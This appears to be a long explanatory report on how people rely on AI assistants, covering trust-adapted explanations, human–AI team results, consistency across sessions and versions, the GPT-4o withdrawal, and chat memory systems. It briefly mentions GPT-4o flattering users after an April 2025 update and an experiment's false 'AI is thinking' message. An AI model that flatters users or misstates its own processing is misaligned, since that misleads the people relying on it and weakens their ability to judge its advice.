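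When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses they had disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the experiments, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was 0.80 to 0.95, far higher than in most studies of trust and reliance. But these figures compare average behaviour at each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions.

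The interventions had these effects compared with showing only an answer and its confidence:

| Intervention | When shown | Mistakes avoided | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation supporting the AI's answer | Trust of 4 or lower | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | 10–19% |
| Reasons the AI's answer might be wrong | Trust above 8 | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | 8–20% |

Each range covers the doctors, a group that answered science questions with a calibrated AI, and a group that answered them with an overconfident AI. The supporting explanations helped most when the AI was overconfident. Showing both kinds of explanation in the same session, each at its own level of trust, worked better than showing only one kind.

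Always showing explanations was less useful. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. On the science questions with a calibrated AI, constant explanations made people with low trust reject correct advice even more often. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these people had seen so many convincing explanations for wrong answers that they stopped believing any explanations.

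They also tested delays without explanation. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before they could accept the advice reduced over-reliance. For ten seconds before the answer appeared, people with low trust saw a message that the AI was thinking. This didn't help, and the message was false because the AI did no extra reasoning.

Finally, they replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. The model answered each question ten times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. When trust was high, the software showed an argument for the other answer if any of the ten attempts had produced one. The results cover only disagreements:

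| | Usual advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The gains are large, but part of them may not come from adaptation. In the experiments with supporting explanations, people who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and the wait itself may have caused some of the improvement. The comparisons also include only decisions made when trust was low or high, and the interventions could change whose decisions those were. If an explanation restores someone's trust, their later decisions no longer count as low-trust, so the low-trust decisions made with explanations come from a different mix of people than those made without.

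A real assistant would also have to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to do this from the course of the interaction, such as using the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. The best estimate had a correlation of 0.51 with the trust people reported. None was good at detecting moments of low or high trust, with F1 scores of 0.5 or less, where 1 is perfect. A method would score 0.5, for example, if half the moments it flagged were wrong and it missed half the real ones. An assistant could ask people to rate their trust instead, but few would want to do that after every answer.

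High trust can be appropriate. If the assistant is much more accurate than the user, having it argue against its own advice could lead her to reject correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that later systems compare the user's trust with the assistant's reliability, as Ding and colleagues tried to do with their chatbot.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Better reliance matters if it improves results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising in tasks where people created something, such as a text. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

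A later reanalysis of the same literature, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Human–AI combinations did relatively better in studies that told participants whether each decision had been right. Explanations tended to accompany good joint results when people got this feedback and poor ones when they didn't, perhaps because people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. But few of the studies gave feedback, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

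Gor and colleagues found a clear benefit from working together:

| Who answers | Share right |
|---|---|
| Human team alone | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever of the two AIs is right, if either is | 77.6% |
| Team after seeing both AIs | 81.7% |

The teams did better than they would have by choosing the right AI every time one of their two AIs was right, because they sometimes knew what neither AI did and occasionally worked out an answer that nobody had started with. They also improved with practice. When the AIs disagreed on the hardest questions, teams chose the right AI 27% of the time at first and 75% later.

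However, the setting favoured cooperation, because the players were experts and the organisers commissioned questions on which people and AIs would have different weaknesses. A random AI is also an easy baseline to beat. The AI systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so a team that always copied the strongest one might have done almost as well as the teams did. The drafting rules prevented this by making teams share out the AIs.

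In another phase of the game, an AI could answer without asking its team, and the team could silence it for the rest of the game. A wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance to answer that question. Eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. However, 73% of the decisions to silence an AI came after the best moment. People can evidently judge when to let an AI act alone, but they may have to see it fail first.

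### When checking isn't worth it

If an AI is much better than its user, even careful checking may do harm. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of 100 answers right. The user spends two minutes checking each one, corrects three of the five errors and wrongly changes two right answers. She ends with 96 right answers, a gain of one after more than three hours of checking. If she had wrongly changed four right answers, she would have ended with 94, one fewer than if she hadn't checked.

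Whether the extra right answer is worth three hours depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It clearly isn't worth it for a list of suggested film titles, but it may be for drug doses. In cases between these, the user can check only the answers that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most damage if they were. A confidence score with good discrimination can help her find the ones most likely to be wrong.

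Like permission prompts, other interruptions may lose their effect if they appear too often. In *Adjust for Trust*, counter-explanations worked less well when people saw them every time. Showing them only when trust is high saves time and attention.

People who follow a stronger AI without checking its answers won't notice when the provider replaces the model or when their questions change to ones it handles badly. Short experiments don't measure this risk. Checking a random sample of answers would reveal these problems with much less work than checking every answer, even if it corrected few mistakes directly.

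### What developers ask of their assistants

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to acknowledge what it doesn't know and to convey no more or less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve her programming, Claude should help her do that. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping her find other sources of support.

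OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec says models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, and should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A false message that the AI is thinking would seem to break the honesty rule, even if it improved people's decisions.

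OpenAI's Model Spec limits how far an assistant should go in protecting people from their own choices. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the Spec's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she will eventually want as her decision. This resembles cognitive forcing, except that the model has to judge when a prompt to reflect is appropriate.

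The constitution's standard differs from the one researchers use because it depends on whether a person would approve of relying on the assistant at all. A student who copies 20 correct answers could score perfectly in an experiment and still be relying on the assistant in a way she would regret.

Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that models follow it. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring new ways to train them. Even a model that followed the rules on uncertainty perfectly could express only the uncertainty it had, and users would still have to notice it.

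## Measuring consistency from one session to the next

A user can rely on what she learned about an assistant in an earlier session only if it still behaves in much the same way. Cross-session consistency is how similarly an assistant answers and behaves when the same matter comes up in separate sessions. Researchers measure it by asking the same thing in separate sessions, but when the answers differ, they have to work out why.

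### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model usually picks each token at random, favouring the more likely ones. One different word early in a reply can lead to a different conclusion. Two new sessions can therefore produce different answers even when the request, the product and the model are the same.

The user may also word her request differently, or make it after other messages. The product may add memories from earlier sessions or give the model less time to reason, and the company may have replaced the model. A tester can isolate each cause by changing it and holding the others fixed:

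| Cause | What the tester changes |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing: she sends the identical request in several new sessions |
| Wording | The phrasing, but not what the request asks for |
| Surrounding context | The messages or files that come before the request |
| Memory | Whether memory is on, or what it contains |
| Product settings | One setting, such as how long the model reasons |
| Changed model | The version of the model |

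Random sampling affects all of these tests, so the tester has to repeat each version of the request. Suppose an assistant recommends renting over buying in seven of ten sessions with one wording and in five of ten with another. A gap that size could easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) collected ChatGPT's answers for an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with memory turned off and a new chat for each prompt, so no answer could depend on an earlier one.

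Ordinary users often can't keep the model the same from one session to the next. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, combined two models with a router that chose between them for each query, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Developers who use a model through an API (a programming interface) can often request a fixed, dated version and compare it with newer ones for as long as the company keeps it available.

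### Agreement and being right every time

A simple measure of consistency is agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen runs give the same answer. If $n$ is the number of runs and $n_a$ the number that gave answer $a$, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

An assistant that answers "yes" in eight of ten runs and "no" in two has an agreement of (56 + 2)/90, or 0.64.

Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an assistant that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score of 1. Perfect agreement also isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for café names two days in a row probably wants new ones, and an assistant that was wrong last week shouldn't repeat the mistake. With free text, the tester has to decide what should stay the same, such as the dose of a medicine, and compare only that.

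When questions have right answers, two assistants with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. The first is always right on 90 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other ten. The second has a 90% chance of being right on each question. If a tester asks every question four times, the first assistant will be right all four times on 90 questions, and the second on about 66 (0.9⁴ = 0.656).

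A user can learn which questions the first assistant gets wrong, but asking it again won't reveal a mistake. The second assistant's errors follow no pattern a user could learn, but asking again will usually expose one because the next answer will probably be right.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both average accuracy and whether models were right every time, using questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter a picture without changing the task. Eighteen models answered each prompt six times, without tools or earlier messages.

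If a model is right in $c$ of $n$ runs, the chance that $k$ of those runs, picked at random, are all right is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The researchers used $k = 4$, so a prompt that a model got right in five of six runs scores 5/15, or one third. They multiplied the scores of the four prompts in a family to get the chance that all 16 answers are right. This test is severe, because one wrong answer among a family's 24 runs lowers its score from 1 to one third, even though 96% of the answers were right.

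The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right only 86% of the time. These are the results for some of the 18 models:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

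If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better because their errors clustered on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs. The 86% therefore reflects repeated mistakes as well as random ones, and a user would not discover the repeated ones by asking again.

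Success on one prompt was also a poor guide to success on its near-copies. In most of the families where it made any error, each of the top 12 models got just one prompt wrong and answered the other three correctly in every run. Kelly and colleagues see this as a failure to use an ability consistently. But some variants were evidently harder than they looked. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. Changes that seem superficial to a person may affect a model's answers, particularly in pictures, since visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers.

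Reasoning effort also affected consistency. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 81% of cases with high effort and 63% with low effort. Its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only three points on visual tasks. A product that lowered the effort between sessions could therefore become noticeably less reliable at arithmetic, even with the same model.

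The figures overstate how often models are inconsistent on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one model on a test panel fail. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering correctly 91% of the time on the original prompts in the final set. Nobody tested whether they could get 16 in a row.

### When a new version replaces the old one

An update can make an assistant more accurate and still disrupt what its users have learned about it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then releases a new version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients.

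Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues adapt the idea to AI with a compatibility score:

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

Suppose the old version was right on 80 of 100 questions and the new one is right on 88, including 70 of those 80:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
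|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The new version is better overall, but it correctly handles only 70 of the 80 cases the old version got right, for a compatibility score of 0.875. With 12 errors in 100 cases, the lowest possible score was 0.85. If the two versions' errors were independent, the expected score would be 0.88, so the old version's record does not help users predict where the new one will fail.

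Suppose a user has learned which 20 questions the old version gets wrong and answers those correctly herself, so she ends with 100 right answers. If she keeps the same habit after the update, she accepts the ten new errors and ends with 90. The update lowers her score even though her reliance on the old version was well calibrated, while a user who accepts every answer without checking goes from 80 right answers to 88.

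Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time, recommended an answer for each object. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing.

Always accepting would earn nothing on average, because the expected gain (0.8 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 16). To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, some players got a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, this version's errors stayed within the old pattern, for example occurring only on small blue squares, while for another it made new kinds of errors.

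Players whose updated Marvin made new kinds of errors did worse than players who got no update, while those whose updated Marvin kept the old error pattern did better. Performance stabilized once players had learned the new pattern.

The payments made this result more likely. A player who knew exactly when Marvin failed could earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of only 0.2 cents, while each new error she accepted cost her 16 cents. An incompatible update would matter less where mistakes do little harm or the improvement is large. Players also learned the result of every decision immediately, which users of real assistants often don't.

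Developers can't assume that a better model will be compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, giving the second model in each pair 25 times as much data. The second model was better in every pair, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The researchers then added a training penalty for errors on cases that the old model had got right. At first this raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but increasing the penalty further made the new model noticeably less accurate.

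The score counts all of the old version's right answers equally, including those a particular user never relied on. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) instead fits the penalty to individual users, with the aim of losing less accuracy for the same compatibility.

Published results for recent chatbots usually show how much a new version improved but not what it newly got wrong. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 1 point on a single try and by 9 points on all 16 tries. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 by 8 and 24 points, respectively. These totals don't show how many prompts the older version solved and the newer one failed, which a user familiar with the older version would need to know.

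### Does an assistant keep its character?

People also get used to an assistant's tone, and a new version can change it. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the common complaint that OpenAI's newer models had lost the empathy of GPT-4o. They wrote 14 emotional conversations of ten turns each, such as one with a person having panic attacks, and ran each one five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The user's messages and all the settings stayed the same. Another language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

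| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy hardly differed, while the newer models were better at recognising danger and somewhat more inclined to give advice best left to a professional. Changes within conversations were larger than the averages suggest. When a child disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. GPT-5-mini's scores for recognising the crisis also varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.03 compared with 2.26 for GPT-4o, though these figures combine differences between conversations with differences between runs of the same one.

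Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy, but their evidence doesn't settle that. They instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden differences in how warm the models were by default, and scores close to 9 left little room for one model to stand out. They also tested the smallest GPT-5 model through the API, while most of the people complaining had used larger models in ChatGPT. Two replies can earn the same empathy score and still differ in humour, length or familiarity, and a regular user might regret losing any of these.

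The study compared versions, so it can't show how much one version's character varies between ordinary sessions. The same method could measure that if a tester ran one scripted conversation in many new sessions and recorded the range of scores. The tester would then count a new version as changed only if its scores fell outside that range.

Models from different companies also express doubt at different rates. When models answered incorrectly in Kelly and colleagues' study, Anthropic's hedged or offered alternatives 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. A user who switches assistants may therefore have to relearn how much a confident tone means. The researchers didn't count hedging in correct answers, so we can't tell from these figures which company's models hedge in a way that better indicates whether an answer is wrong.

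### How people respond to inconsistency

People tend to trust an assistant less when they notice contradictions in its answers. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual questions. ChatGPT gave one participant 2008 as the year Tesla's first car came out, then changed it to 2006. The participant asked three more rounds of questions to check the details and reached the right answer.

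In the main experiment, 308 people in the United States each answered eight difficult questions with help from an assistant that was wrong half the time. Three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the assistant stated that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

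| Wrong answer given with | People who agreed with it |
|---|---|
| A consistent explanation | 83.3% |
| A self-contradictory explanation | 69.7% |
| No explanation | about 73% |

The contradictions seem to have cancelled the extra persuasion that an explanation provides, without making people much more sceptical than they were of a bare answer. Nearly 70% still agreed, even though simple arithmetic could expose the mistake about Brazil. The researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, and there were only three, so something else about those questions might explain the difference. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether inconsistency helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes them accept fewer of both.

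Contradictions between sessions are probably harder to notice, because the user has to remember what the assistant said last time. An assistant could reveal them by showing several answers at once. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), people who saw ten answers to the same prompt compared them and took agreement as a sign of reliability. One participant thought varied answers showed how much the model knew, so variation doesn't always lower trust.

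Agreement between runs is a reasonable sign of reliability when a model's errors vary from run to run, but not when the same errors recur every time. Such recurring errors account for half of the shortfall on *Humanity's First Exam*.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. According to the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and users who reopened an existing GPT-4o chat got replies from GPT-5.

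Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

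Users who chose GPT-4o could still get a different model. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a conversation about a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model the user had selected. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how such changes became part of the dispute.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had improved the personality of newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, the share among those who could choose it was higher.

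Posts from the campaign suggest what these users had expected to last. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment. Some people had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building prompts around them, and the replacement made part of that knowledge useless, much as the new Marvin did for the players. Others thought of the model as an individual, including one who wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui" about a companion.

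Losing the choice seems to have been a separate grievance. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned this loss, against 14.9% of other posts. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could give two reasons. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into these categories.

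Both samples consist of people who cared enough to post under a protest hashtag. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270, or about ten posts each. The samples show what committed users valued, but not how many others preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change. Wanting a model to stay the same doesn't make trust in it appropriate, since people can become attached to an assistant that flatters them, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update.

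Users have made similar complaints about later replacements. In November 2026, Blake reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) that fans of that model considered its successor, GPT-6.2, inferior. Such users may be right about their own work even if the new model is better on average, because an update with low compatibility can fail on the tasks they used the old model for.

Checking their claims requires access to the old version. According to Wu, as of August 2026 OpenAI had not offered a fixed API copy of the later GPT-4o that people had used in ChatGPT. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that OpenAI planned to withdraw the earliest copy on 23 October. Without access to a version, outside researchers can compare it with its successors only by using saved answers.

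## How assistants carry information between sessions

An assistant's answers can change between sessions even if the model stays the same, because the product may have kept information from earlier sessions. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model itself holds a conversation only in a temporary cache, which is cleared when the conversation ends.

Suppose Erin tells an assistant in March that her doctor has told her not to take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. In June she opens a new session and asks what to take for a sore back. Without memory of the earlier session, the assistant may suggest ibuprofen unless she repeats the warning. Repeating it is tedious, but the assistant's behavior is predictable because she knows it has only what she has typed in the current session.

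### From one conversation to the next

A memory system extracts information from a conversation, stores it, and later retrieves some of it and inserts that text into a new prompt. During or after Erin's March session, a language model reads the messages and writes short statements such as "Erin is training for a half-marathon" and "Erin avoids ibuprofen". These statements leave out the rest of the conversation, including the reason she avoids the drug. The compression can be severe. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) tested three memory systems on simulated conversations of up to eight messages. On moral questions, one of the systems, Mem0, returned an average of 1.3 memories totaling 47 tokens.

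Systems store the results in different forms. Mem0 keeps plain statements, while Zep keeps a graph in which a link labeled "training for" might connect Erin to the half-marathon. MemOS adds details such as the period a statement covers.

An agent can also use files or write notes for itself. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested both on questions about an agent's earlier work on websites. In one system, a model wrote notes on events and strategies as each work record arrived. Another saved the complete records as files and had a coding agent search them for each question. The file-based system answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for the strongest existing retrieval method, probably in part because nobody had to decide in advance what would matter. But it took about two minutes per question, which is too slow for most conversations.

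When Erin asks about her back, the system searches the store for related text. It usually compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so a question about back pain can match a note about a stiff spine. It may also match keywords. The statement about ibuprofen might rank first, or it might rank below several notes about running injuries and not be retrieved.

Finally, the product places the retrieved text before her question, usually in the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest design, in which the product skips the search and inserts every stored statement each time. That works for a short list but not for years of conversations. With either design, the model can use only the stored text that the product puts in the prompt.

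### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, saved notes during a chat, mostly when the user asked it to. A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and updates what ChatGPT remembers. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new version that no longer depends on the saved notes and produces a written profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product can also use past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It looks for personal context only when that seems likely to improve the answer.

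Claude saves information as separate topics during a conversation, so a deadline that changes in one chat should be up to date in the next. Searching old chats is a separate feature for paying users, and each search appears as a step in the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that each project, a separate workspace, has its own memory. Something a user mentions inside a project may therefore be unavailable in chats outside it.

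Gemini stores facts and instructions that users ask it to save, and can refer to past chats. With permission, it also searches other Google products, so much of the information it uses may be things the user never told any assistant. In an example from *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a user asks for restaurants near her hotel. Gemini looks for the trip in her email, then for earlier restaurant reservations that show what she likes. A user's emails and photos can far exceed what fits in the model's prompt, so the system selects and condenses them.

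### How the stored information goes wrong

An assistant that fails to retrieve a fact can still give an answer that looks complete. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) illustrates this with the test question "How many different doctors did I visit?" The user had mentioned three doctors, in three of 45 past sessions. A simple system retrieved ten sessions by similarity of meaning, missed all three that mattered, and answered that there was no record of any doctor visits. A wider search found all three, but the model still had to recognise that two mentions of Dr Patel meant one doctor, and to ignore a colonoscopy that the user was only considering.

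A user who switches to another assistant can lose more information. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes an import tool that has the old assistant write a summary for the user to paste into Gemini. Gemini won't receive anything the summary leaves out unless the user also imports their chat history.

Stored facts also go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who once asked for dinner suggestions in Singapore and still gets takeaway suggestions there long after flying home. The new background process is meant to rewrite a note about an upcoming trip to say that it happened once the dates have passed. But if the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, the updated memory would be false. Gemini makes a similar mistake when it treats a booking as proof that someone attended an event, or recommends the sequel to a book the user returned.

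Other errors occur when an assistant has a true fact but not its circumstances. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a model that sees hundreds of photos from a golf course and concludes that the user loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son. The statement "Erin avoids ibuprofen" has the same weakness, because it doesn't show that the doctor's advice may no longer apply if she stops taking the tablets. Bensal and colleagues found that extraction can also keep a user's misconception and drop the assistant's correction.

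A new statement can conflict with an old one without mentioning it. Suppose Erin has told an assistant that she is training for an October race, and in May she says that she has torn a knee ligament and can't run until winter. She doesn't mention the race, but she can no longer run it. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark with 400 such conflicts, tests models with three types of question. In Erin's case, a tester could ask whether she is still training, ask how she should pace Saturday's run, which wrongly assumes that she is, or ask for a weekend plan. The request for a weekend plan is the closest to ordinary use and contains no hint that anything has changed.

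A system that replaces an old statement only when a new one covers the same subject would keep both the injury and the race. Even direct corrections can fail. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may recommend a steakhouse a week after a user tells it she doesn't usually eat steak.

### How well assistants recall earlier sessions

LongMemEval, a benchmark from 2024, asks 500 questions about chat histories of roughly 40 to 60 sessions each. *MemReader* (2026) gives these scores for three memory systems:

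| System | What the user said | What the assistant said | Facts that changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 92.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% | 63.8% |
| Mem0 | 82.9% | 26.8% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| Memobase | 92.9% | 23.2% | 89.7% | 72.4% |

The overall score also covers questions about preferences, dates and information from several sessions. Mem0 and Memobase usually recalled what users had said, but only about a quarter of what the assistant had said. A person whose assistant can recall her diet might reasonably expect it to find the recipe it gave her last week, but an assistant using either system often wouldn't.

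The best systems now score far higher. Chanhnourack's own product answered 479 of the 500 questions correctly in one run and 475 in another, or about 95%. He developed it on the same questions, so it may do worse on new ones. When an AI judge graded the first run's answers again, three verdicts changed, so a lead of one or two questions over a rival shows very little. Another project reported 481 correct answers, but it used a version of the test that supplies only the relevant sessions, about two per question.

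Recall also depends on the model that reads the retrieved text. Given the same text, the models Chanhnourack tried got between 93 and 479 questions right, although some also had different tools and extra context. An update to the model could therefore change how well an assistant seems to remember, even if its memory store stays the same.

High scores on LongMemEval don't show that an assistant can keep up with a changing life. Uddin and colleagues calculate that 85% of its questions require information from no more than two earlier sessions. Their own benchmark, Memora, simulates ten people over a week, a month or a quarter and penalises answers that use outdated information:

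$$\text{score} = \max\bigl(0,\; P - \lambda(1-F)\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_f}{N_p + N_f}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, and $F$ is the share of the outdated facts that it correctly leaves out. $N_p$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of current and outdated facts on the checklist. Suppose an answer to Erin should include three current facts and leave out two outdated ones, but includes all five. Then $P$ is 1, $F$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, for a score of 0.6. The answer would get full marks on a test of recall alone. Even 0.6 seems too high for a training plan that includes a race she can't run.

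These are results for three of the six memory systems in the study, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| System | Remembering: week | Remembering: quarter | Recommending: week | Recommending: quarter | Reasoning: week | Reasoning: quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 11.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 52.6 | 38.5 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 1.0 |

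Every score fell as the history grew. The simulated people have about 22 conversations a day, so an ordinary user might take years to build a comparable history. All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to write their answers, which may explain some of the weak reasoning.

The researchers examined 25 errors by the best-performing system on each task. Outdated information caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 errors in remembering and contributed to all 25 errors in reasoning. In one case, a user who had logged expenses against a monthly budget got a vague assurance that she was within it instead of the amount left.

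In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT's success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. On prompts where the passage of time affects the right answer, the rate rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in 2026. OpenAI chose the prompts itself. Even at the 2026 rate for recalling facts, an assistant that needs three facts for a request would recall all three only 57% of the time, assuming it recalls each independently.

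Most of these tests score answers. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) instead checks what an agent has done, including whether it acted on the latest information. An agent that can state a customer's new address when asked might still send a parcel to the old one.

### What users can see, change and delete

All three companies let people inspect and correct at least some of what their assistants remember:

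| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what it keeps | Summary of the main points | List of saved topics | List of saved information |
| Correct it | Edit the summary or correct it in a chat | Edit the topic or correct it in a chat | Edit the entry or correct it in a chat |
| Keep a chat out of memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |
| Stop using memory | Turn memory off, with or without deleting the summary | Pause it or erase it permanently | Turn off saved information, past chats or connected apps |

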